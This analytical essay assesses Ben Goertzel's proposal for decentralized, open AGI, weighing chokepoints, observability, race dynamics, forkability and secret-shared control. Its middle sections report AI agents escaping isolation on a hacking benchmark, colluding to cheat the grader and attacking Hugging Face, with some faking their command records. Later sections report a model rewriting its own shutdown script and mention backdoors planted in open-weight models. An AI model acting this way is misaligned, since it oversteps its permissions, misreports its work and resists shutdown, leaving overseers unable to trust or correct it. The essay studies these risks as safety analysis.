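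A forecast of 2029 looks much less eccentric now than it would have in 2006, mainly because large language models have progressed so rapidly. Goertzel does not expect these models to become AGI by themselves. If a machine with human-level intelligence does appear in 2029, somebody else may well have built it, and he would then have been wrong about the method despite predicting the right date.

### Other projects with the same aim

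Sentient, a company whose founders include Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain firm Polygon, also wants AGI to be open and community-owned. It raised $85 million in 2024 and has focused on getting people paid for contributing to open models, partly by hiding "fingerprints" in a model so that its makers can show when someone else is using it. This is a narrower technical problem than Goertzel's because it doesn't require a new theory of intelligence.

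*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes eleven rules, which it calls axioms, for using a blockchain to make AGI behave safely, whoever builds it. Developers would store an AGI's ethics on a blockchain, where nobody could secretly alter or delete them, and put those values at the root of the system that controls its behaviour. Every important component would have its own identity code, and a permanent record would show who had used it. Smart contracts would enforce the rules automatically, since an AGI might turn malevolent within a fraction of a second, too fast for people to respond. Each generation of AGI would make a contract with the next to preserve the same values as AGI evolves.

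Carlson defines morality as the absence of force and fraud, so any voluntary exchange counts as moral. This standard is easier to check than human happiness, but it would allow an extremely persuasive machine to talk people into giving it everything they own. Carlson recognizes this problem and also concedes that the axioms alone do not seem to prevent a single AI from gaining overwhelming power.

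A blockchain can protect a rule from tampering, but it can't make a machine follow the rule. If programmers connect an AGI's ethical principles to its behaviour badly, the AGI won't follow them, even though the blockchain keeps them intact. The record of components is also limited to those that somebody registers.

Carlson also disagrees with Goertzel about openness. Under the first axiom, people would need a licence from the owners to use AGI technology, because a freely available method of self-improvement could give malevolent people and machines unlimited power. Goertzel publishes his ideas and most of his code, and is generally happy for others to copy them.

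## The argument that a decentralized network is the safest route

In the first of his 2026 posts on avoiding catastrophe, Goertzel responds to two rival plans for a world in which AI improves AI. Anthropic wanted the industry to keep the option of slowing down or pausing. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead and to make defensive uses of AI grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel thinks each company has identified one way to influence the outcome and mistaken it for a complete solution. In his view, seven conditions determine which kind of development is safer, and neither speed nor openness is safe or dangerous in itself. He argues that Hyperon running on ASI:Chain is the best bet available because its design pushes all seven conditions toward survival.

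### Acatastrophe

Goertzel distinguishes two senses of "alignment", the usual word for the goal of AI safety. In the warm sense, an aligned AGI shares human goals, while in the cold sense it never does anything horrible to humans, whatever it may want. He calls the cold sense **acatastrophe** and thinks it is enough for almost every serious argument about AGI and extinction. An AGI could meet this standard even if its tastes and ultimate aims were incomprehensible. It might also fail to meet it despite having thoroughly human values, since most of the people who have caused mass destruction weren't psychopaths and had human values of a sort.

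Goertzel's list of catastrophes includes extinction, enslavement, torment and replacement by force, even by something magnificent. He differs from his friend Dan Faggella, who argues that the highest aim of AGI is a "worthy successor" to which people would gladly leave the future. Goertzel would accept a change that people chose for themselves over generations, such as moving their minds into computers.

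Goertzel uses the distinction against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 to 20 percent and hopes somebody can give superintelligence maternal instincts. Goertzel objects that Hinton fears the worst outcome but offers only the most demanding remedy, a machine that loves people.

The distinction is useful, but the standard is higher than it sounds. Goertzel also counts "ruining rather than enhancing" people's lives as a catastrophe, so somebody has to decide what ruins a life. In a decentralized world, every AGI also has to meet the standard. If there were 1,000 AGIs, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one would cause one. A network of many AGIs therefore needs some way to contain the ones that fail.

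### The seven conditions

| Condition | The question it asks | What Goertzel claims for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first real AGI need a giant, expensive computer that governments can find and watch? | No, it will run on scattered, ordinary machines |
| Observability | Can people tell what a near-AGI is doing, whether it has rewritten itself, and whether someone has copied it? | Yes, because people can read much of its reasoning |
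| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed things up steadily or in a sudden leap? | Unknown, but people can follow each improvement |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone, for any purpose? | A copy loses the advantages of the live network |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network keep pulling ahead of any breakaway group? | Yes, because every participant adds to it |
| Offense–defense | Does an early edge in AI help attackers or defenders more? | Many watchers help defenders, though not reliably against engineered diseases |
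| Stewardship | Do those in charge want what is good for people, and are they competent? | A broad community is closer to human welfare than a company or state |

If AGI needs giant computers, governments can choose between keeping it closed and letting it spread. If it doesn't, Goertzel thinks they have no such choice, and all that remains is to decide which kind of open system is safest. Either way, somebody must still make the AGI acatastrophic, and openness only affects who has to do it, who can check the result and who can evade the safeguards.

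He gives no probabilities or weights, so his claim that the design is the "strongest available bet" is hard to check. He says it takes the one path that avoids every failure. If that path required seven favourable answers, each with an independent 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all seven would be only 48 percent. The true figure could be higher because some conditions can compensate for others, as when defenders have the advantage and a bad fork matters less. A closed project would also need several things to go right, so this calculation is not an argument for secrecy.

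### Giant computers or scattered ones

Goertzel's claim that nobody can keep AGI closed depends partly on the success of projects like his own. His best reply to anyone who would stop Hyperon to preserve the chokepoint is that others would eventually find equally efficient methods. That is likely in the long run, but even ten years in which AGI projects could be seen and counted would help anyone trying to negotiate a treaty.

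Today's systems still need giant computers, largely because their processors must exchange data quickly. *Agora* (2026) explains that the standard methods for training large models assume delays of a few millionths of a second between processors and connections that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Home connections are thousands of times slower, and home users may switch their computers off at any moment. Scattered machines also differ from one another, and slow ones can hold up fast ones. According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), even a single institution, the Ohio Supercomputer Center, runs three generations of processors.

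Researchers get around this by having the machines exchange less data. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), each participant trained its own copy of a language model for a while, then sent the others a summary of how its copy had changed, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Anyone could join or leave, whereas earlier projects of this kind had relied on approved contributors. The model has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The paper calls this the largest collaborative training run of its kind so far and reports results competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale.

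A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run by multiplying parameters by training tokens by six. By this estimate, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, took about 80 times as many. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly a thousand times as many. If the gap between decentralized runs and the largest centralized ones shrank by a factor of four each year, a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close.

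A decentralized network might not find enough volunteers to match a large company's computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how a company could split a training run that needs 10 gigawatts of power across ten one-gigawatt sites. Using the same amount of power on volunteers' computers, at 500 watts each, would take 20 million computers. Home computers were also poorly suited to training Covenant-72B, because every participant held a complete copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 144 gigabytes, several times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. *Agora* is an attempt to let such cards take part by giving each one only a section of the model.

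"Distributed" can therefore describe two different things, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company linking several of its own data centers from a community training a model over the internet. Only community training threatens the chokepoint. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a company spreading one run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but each site would use about as much electricity as a large aluminium smelter, so inspectors could find them all.

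Goertzel can answer that these are all language models, and that Hyperon's methods, though still unproven at scale, need far less communication. Even if they work, a company with a giant computer could run them faster. The evidence so far supports a modest version of his claim, which is that strangers can train a useful model together over the internet, though not yet one anywhere near the frontier.

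### Reading the system's reasoning

Goertzel says that people can inspect Hyperon more directly than a neural network, by reading its chains of logical inference, searching its store of knowledge, examining the small programs it evolves and tracing where its attention goes. He argues that a closed laboratory may control its system without really seeing what the system is doing.

A line of reasoning can be too long for a person to check even if every step is readable. If a conclusion rests on five premises, each of which rests on five more, and so on through ten levels, the bottom level contains almost 10 million statements. A person who checked one every ten seconds would need more than 13 working years to get through them. But an inspector could search for every inference that mentions deceiving a human, or look only at the premises that affected the conclusion most, and no one can search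 a neural network's weights that way.

Such a search works only if the system describes its thoughts in terms that people recognize. Goertzel and Pitt admitted in 2012 that each copy of OpenCog would learn many new concepts from its own experience, and that these might not translate easily into a shared vocabulary. They planned a translation tool, Psynese, so that one OpenCog could understand another. Human inspectors will need such a tool even more than the machines do. Goertzel and Pitt also reported that most AGI researchers doubt that a system using only explicit logic could reach advanced AGI with realistic computing power, so OpenCog combined logic with neural-style components.

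Combining neural networks with logic limits what inspectors can see. Suppose a neural network processes a camera image and outputs "this visitor has permission to enter", and the logic engine validly deduces that it should unlock the door. If that output is wrong, through error or manipulation, an inspector can follow every step of the deduction but cannot see how the network produced it. The more Hyperon relies on language models to turn observations into statements, the more of its processing will be hidden from inspectors.

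The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to inspect large amounts of AI reasoning, even when it is readable. OpenAI's agents had written out their reasoning in something close to English. Two staff members and a contractor from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, studied the records, which included about 1,300 very long transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits in six days and had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents doing the reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

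Some of the records were also false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. Goertzel's design guards against this well on ASI:Chain, where other nodes check a program by running it again. They would get a different result and reject the false record. But he expects most of Hyperon's reasoning to run on ordinary servers, where this protection wouldn't apply unless somebody else repeated the work.

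Observability is probably Hyperon's best feature, even with these limits. But readable logic doesn't depend on openness, and neither do most of the nine methods from 2012. Openness only lets outsiders read the logic too.

### Takeoff and the lead of the whole network

Goertzel doesn't claim to know how fast takeoff will be, but he argues that it is safer at any speed if people can follow it. He also argues that Hyperon's improvements would be programs it had proposed and tested, rather than an unexplained jump inside a neural network.

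Participants in a decentralized network might be able to follow a takeoff without being able to stop it. Shapira titles one part of his debate with Goertzel "FOOM in a Matter of Months" ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Ethereum's users needed almost five weeks to reverse the DAO theft, although everybody could see what had happened. A network that took that long to reject a dangerous update would be in serious trouble if its AGI doubled its abilities every week. Goertzel could reply that participants might agree on automatic limits beforehand. That could work, but they would have to choose the limits before they knew which improvements were dangerous.

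He also expects the whole network to stay ahead of any splinter group, because having more participants gives it richer knowledge and helps it improve faster. Open projects have sometimes beaten concentrated ones in this way. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia, and Microsoft closed its encyclopedia Encarta in 2009. But an encyclopedia divides easily into articles that people can write separately. If a tenth of the work on an AGI has to happen in sequence, adding contributors can't make the project more than ten times faster. Contributors also have to coordinate, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten people to almost 500,000 among a thousand.

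A concentrated project can also read everything the open network publishes, use the network's services and add its own secret work. Goertzel replies that nobody can copy the live network itself, with its shared and constantly updated model of the world. This would help the network compete with a small fork that has little computing power, but it would help much less against a company with a thousand times more computing power, its own data and millions of users.

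The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this part of his argument. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They shared tools, specialized, and passed on their notes when their time ran out. But they also duplicated work, overwrote one another's files, and confidently spread false theories. One agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, so part of the success may be due to a few coordinators.

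### A race between teams

The network's rivals will keep working while it grows. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of how teams might trade safety for speed. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level. Only the fastest team's AI affects the outcome, and that team's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

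The result depends on how much the teams mind losing, which the model calls enmity, or *e*. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's AI has only a 30 percent chance of being safe. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance doubles to 60 percent.

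More teams usually mean a smaller lead. Suppose chance spreads capabilities evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum.

| Number of teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. If the two teams in the table knew nothing about either team's capability, including their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

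This seems to count against Goertzel's proposal, since his network would add a team to the race and help lagging teams catch up, an effect of openness that Bostrom warned about. Goertzel wants to speed up everyone's research because his own group could reach AGI first, which is how a competitor in such a race might be expected to think.

But the model counts competing teams, and a thousand developers who work on one network and share its benefits are one team. If the network drew in people who would otherwise have started rival projects, the number of teams would fall. The model also doesn't apply if safety work doesn't slow development, if takeoff is slow enough that being first isn't decisive, or if many AGIs end up sharing power. Goertzel hopes for all of this, but he can't assume it while several companies and at least two governments still act as though the winner will take everything.

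### Would AGIs correct one another?

If many AGIs share power, the others might restrain one that goes wrong. Goertzel and Pitt took this idea from Steve Omohundro, who argued that a society of roughly equal AGIs could be safer than a single one. For this to work, they said, the AGIs must have similar ethics and should be able to inspect and understand much of one another's minds. None may suddenly become far more powerful than the rest, although a rogue AGI among similar machines might struggle to take away the resources the others needed to respond.

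The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test so far. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. METR cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that about 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

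The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

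Many agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to participate and another that held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. In a few cases, agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

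The agents could correct one another, but they used this ability mostly to keep the group working well and rarely to stop the attack. They had conventions for vetoing an action or putting it on hold, and after a case of mistaken identity they began to sign messages cryptographically. These practices resemble the identity and coordination tools that Goertzel wants on ASI:Chain. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest, and recruiters pressed others to do the same. A strongly loyal community of AGIs working on a harmful project would be much more dangerous than one selfish AGI.

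The agents differed in important ways from Goertzel's community, whose AGIs would belong to different people, work in public and have a reputation to protect. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had one owner and a common reason to cheat. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may have made them treat messages from unfamiliar agents as instructions. None was assigned to police the others, and none would lose money or reputation by taking part.

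In other respects, though, the agents satisfied the 2012 conditions rather well. They had similar values, and they understood messages so short that METR thought they should have been unintelligible without more context. This made it easier for them to collude. Bostrom's warning about shared flaws applies here too. If ten independent monitors each miss a kind of misconduct 10 percent of the time, all ten will miss it in one case in ten billion, whereas ten identical monitors with the same error rate will all miss it in one case in ten.

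Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and stolen some answers. Compared with the known cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, and one reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks. That explanation isn't very comforting, because Goertzel's AGIs would have tasks too. The attack doesn't refute his idea, since nobody has tried it with varied AGIs and real incentives to report misconduct. But it does shift the burden of proof to the idea's supporters, because having many members who can talk to each other isn't enough to make a community of AGIs police itself.

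### Whether superintelligence tends toward compassion

This policing would be unnecessary if very intelligent machines became kind by themselves. In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values with high probability, even if it started out "kind of nasty". He had tried to convince himself of this but hadn't quite managed to.

Shapira took this as a partial admission of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Goertzel rejected that, calling the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". He is partly right, because the thesis is about what is possible in principle, and people often use it as though it were about what is likely. But anyone who isn't convinced that a superintelligence would become compassionate must accept that it might not, and Shapira's argument depends on little more than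 that.

Shapira then argued that humans and AIs "live on the same game board", so that if one side achieves its goal, the other may be unable to. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". Shapira's picture is crude, since many goals don't conflict and trade can benefit both sides. But some conflicts arise without malice, as when a builder puts a road through an anthill. Goertzel's own concept of acatastrophe makes sense only if such conflicts can happen, and he would not need the seven conditions if he were sure that AGI would be compassionate.

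Shapira summarizes another of Goertzel's positions in the debate as "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting". This position fits poorly with Goertzel's criticism of Hinton, because both men rely on a relationship that evolved between members of one species. Hinton wants the machine to have a mother's feelings toward people, while Goertzel wants people to raise it like a child.

Some people close to Goertzel's project are more worried. The futurist David Wood left SingularityNET's 2025 summit on beneficial AGI in Istanbul convinced that the dangers are real and that the current course is reckless. His *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025) argues that warnings aren't enough, because people who hope that AI will cure ageing won't accept a pause. He wants developers to offer them a safer kind of advanced AI, without autonomy, a will of its own or inscrutable reasoning. His examples include "Scientist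 AI", a term favoured by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and potentially AI on ASI:Chain.

Hyperon's reasoning may be easier to inspect, but Goertzel wants the system to modify itself and form new goals, and his OmegaClaw agents already revise their own code. ASI:Chain could host either the kind of AI that Wood wants or the kind he fears. Wood himself warns that transparency and lack of autonomy are not "silver bullets", and that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw.

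He compares the switch to safer AI with the switch to clean energy, which people make willingly once it costs less than dirty energy. This is a sensible way to win over most developers. But the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, years after solar had become the cheapest source of new electricity in many countries. A single AGI project that refuses to switch might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas a few remaining coal plants would do the climate little harm.

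## Copying and misuse of an open system

The most serious objection to Goertzel's decentralized proposal is that a group that wanted a dangerous AGI could copy an open one instead of building its own. His colleagues might spend years giving Hyperon good goals, but anyone with a working copy could replace those goals. Explicit goals would make this easier, because an attacker could use the same labels as an inspector to find what to change. Nobody could undo the release, since the copies would be on private machines around the world.

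Goertzel calls forkability, the ability to copy and modify a system, "the crux" of his argument. He agrees that ordinary open weights don't prevent misuse, because anyone can download them, train away the safety behaviour and run the result. He wants to build a network whose copies would be worth much less than the original. How strong this protection must be depends partly on how many people could hold a copy.

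### Many copies, many decisions

If each of *n* independent parties has a probability *p* of using its copy dangerously, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one party misbehaves, is 1 percent, and there are 100 parties. The chance that all of them behave is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 63 percent. With 500 parties, it is over 99 percent. Popular software can have so many users that misuse is likely even if each user is very trustworthy. If 100,000 parties have copies and each has only a one in 100,000 chance of misbehaving, the chance that at least one does is again about 63 percent.

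Real parties don't act independently. If they follow the same leaders, they will tend to misbehave together or not at all, which lowers the chance that at least one does. Some who try to cause harm will also fail. But giving a copy to another party never reduces the total risk from misuse.

The problem remains even if everyone with a copy means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers agents who care only about the common good and can each take an initiative that affects everybody. It shows that if each agent follows its own judgement, somebody will take the initiative more often than is best. Suppose ten careful groups have copies of an AGI and are deciding whether to remove its limits on self-improvement. Removing them would be disastrous, but each group independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safe. The chance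 that at least one group goes ahead is about 89 percent. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The published version of *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) proposes that agents in this position should defer more to the judgement of the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support such a rule, as the 2016 paper itself concedes. People have often made progress by ignoring the consensus. In 1984, for example, the physician Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that it caused stomach disease, which most specialists doubted. But he risked only his own health, and the objection is much weaker for an irreversible act that endangers everybody.

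If a dangerous use of an AGI needed the cooperation of five of the 100 parties, the chance of finding five willing ones would be about 0.3 percent, compared with 63 percent when one is enough. Requiring all 100 to agree would go too far, because the most pessimistic party could block everything, including urgent repairs. Goertzel's technical proposal is essentially an attempt to build a network that requires several parties to agree, but not all of them.

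### What open-weight models show

Nobody has released an open AGI, so the best available evidence comes from language models whose developers publish the weights. The lag between these models and the best closed ones is roughly how long it takes for a new ability to become available without the provider's controls.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the British AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. In those attacks the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a closed model released almost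 seven months earlier. One of the attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A long attempt at it cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. For Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, a later result listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months.

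| Who measured it, in 2026 | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that part of this difference may be spurious, because private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse. The hardest skills also seem to reach open models more slowly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2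 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing attack code.

Goertzel's claim that a leading country's AI abilities reach everyone else "within months" is therefore roughly right, though less so for the most dangerous ones. This is a reason not to rely on secrecy for long, but a half-year head start is enough time to repair a lot of software.

The safeguards of open models are much less durable than those of closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, filter their requests, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused only occasionally and usually complied when they asked again.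 The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, also warned that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

GLM-5.2 did somewhat better with openly malicious hacking requests, refusing most of the 30 that CAISI tried. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks in writing attack code that testers gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on the danger because its testers used only prompts and did not remove the model's trained refusals.

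Honest users can also end up with a tampered copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a lasting back door by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. In another experiment, a doctored copy of Alibaba's Qwen leaked a project's passwords when given a trigger. A digital signature can prove that a file is the one its developer published. Testing cannot prove this, because a back door may stay hidden until its trigger appears.

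### What a release adds

Defenders of open models reply that releasing a dangerous ability does little extra harm if everybody already has it. They would judge a release by how much it adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous than equally capable closed ones. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA agree that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, but warn that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

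Under rules it published in December 2026, DeepSeek will judge a model against the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones before releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model approved for DeepSeek's own website will need separate approval for download. This matters because an outside test had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

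Closed systems also leak. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. But Anthropic could ban the accounts it found. According to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, and DeepSeek had no way to cut off people who had downloaded it.

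Measuring only what each release adds can also hide a large total. Suppose every new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available. A reviewer could approve twenty in a row as small steps, and the attacker's chance would have risen by 20 points. The comparison fails for the first real AGI, because nothing like it would be available yet. If Hyperon succeeded as Goertzel hopes, the defence that works for today's open models would not apply to it.

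Several Chinese developers have recently become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The Chinese government had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. These companies had commercial and political reasons for publishing weights, and they changed course as those reasons changed. Goertzel wants a network whose makers could not change course in this way. This would protect users if a company changed its mind, but it would also stop the makers from responding to a new danger.

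### Attack and defence

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

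A study of the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's argument. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone can see the repair before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers found in October that GLM-5.3 could use such repairs to work out the flaws and attack six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Before publishing the model in August, Z.ai had reviewed its security and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems. Those warnings could cover only flaws Z.ai knew about, and anyone can use the model to analyze a new repair the day it appears.

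Firefox's makers can shorten the delay and replace a faulty update within days. Goertzel compares his network to an immune system, with thousands of independent participants looking for threats and sharing repairs. This defense is plausible for software, where a defender can detect the harm and send out a fix. It works less well where many machines never receive updates, and it doesn't work at all for harm that happens before anybody notices.

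### A copy without the network

Goertzel's first answer to copying is a "soft moat". Someone who forked the code would not get the live network, with its participants, marketplace and record of who is trustworthy. He wants the whole network to be able to do things that no part small enough to steal can do, a property he calls super-additivity.

Forks of existing projects give him some support. When Ethereum's community reversed the DAO theft in 2016, a minority kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. It had the same code and history, but most developers and users went with the new version, and Ethereum Classic has been worth only a small fraction as much ever since. But a fork can also take the community with it. In 2010 many OpenOffice volunteers left to start a fork, LibreOffice, which soon overtook the original.

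Goertzel puts the requirement more exactly. Let Cap(*W*) be the ability of the whole network *W*. Let Fork(*W*) be the greatest ability that an attacker with a certain budget and amount of time could get from whatever he managed to copy or rebuild. Let θ be the ability at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe. The network is safe from dangerous forks if

Fork(*W*) < θ < Cap(*W*).

The danger line θ, the ability needed to cause a catastrophe, doesn't rise as the network improves. Suppose θ is 10 and the network's ability is 100. Forks then have to stay below a tenth of the network's ability. If the network improves to 1,000, they have to stay below a hundredth. A fork that always had 5 percent of the network's ability would be below the line at first and above it later. Goertzel's point that forks will fall behind is therefore not enough to rule out a catastrophe, because an attacker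 can cross the line without catching up with the network.

### Splitting the controller

Goertzel's second answer, "cryptographic laterality", is meant to keep forks below that line. It protects Hyperon's inference control, the part that chooses the next step of reasoning. A network that had learned to reason about biology, finance and war could combine what it learned into general methods that a copy trained in only one field would lack. But somebody could steal those methods too, so he proposes never storing a complete copy of them in one place.

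He would use secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10. Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. Node 1 receives *f*(1) = 8. Node 2 receives *f*(2) = 11, which wraps around to 0, and node 3 receives *f*(3) = 14, which wraps around to 3.

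Any two nodes can recover the secret by following the line back to *x* = 0. The value goes from 8 at node 1 to 0 at node 2, which is a step of +3 on the clock, so the value one step before node 1 is 8 − 3 = 5. Nodes 2 and 3 also give a step of +3, and two steps back from 0 is −6, which is 5 on the clock. Nodes 1 and 3 give the same answer. A single node's value doesn't narrow down the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets has exactly one line that passes through 8 at node 1.

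The nodes can also calculate with secrets they don't know. Suppose a second secret, 4, is the start of the line *g*(*x*) = 4 + 2*x*. Each node adds its two shares:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first secret | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Shares of the second secret | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Sums, modulo 11 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

The sums lie on a new line that starts at 9, the total of the two secrets. Any two nodes can combine their sums to get 9 without revealing their shares of the 5 or the 4. Multiplication is harder because the products of the shares lie on a curve instead of a line, so all three nodes must take part. They also need an extra round of messages to turn the result back into shares that any two can use. Since computers can build any calculation from additions and multiplications, the nodes could in principle run the whole controller this way,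 using what cryptographers call secure multiparty computation.

In Goertzel's network, the nodes would hold shares of the numbers that guide the controller's choices, so no machine would ever contain the complete controller. The nodes would jointly score the possible next steps and reveal only a narrow instruction, such as to consult a certain source, request a premise or refuse the task. He describes this kind of intelligence as "an event that the network, as a totality, performs".

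The number of nodes required would depend on the danger. A trivial question might need no special permission, while a task that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of reputable nodes from each field, some independent checkers and a governing group. Goertzel also wants the system's reasoning to depend on knowledge held by these nodes, so that a thief who broke the encryption would still lack knowledge the system needs.

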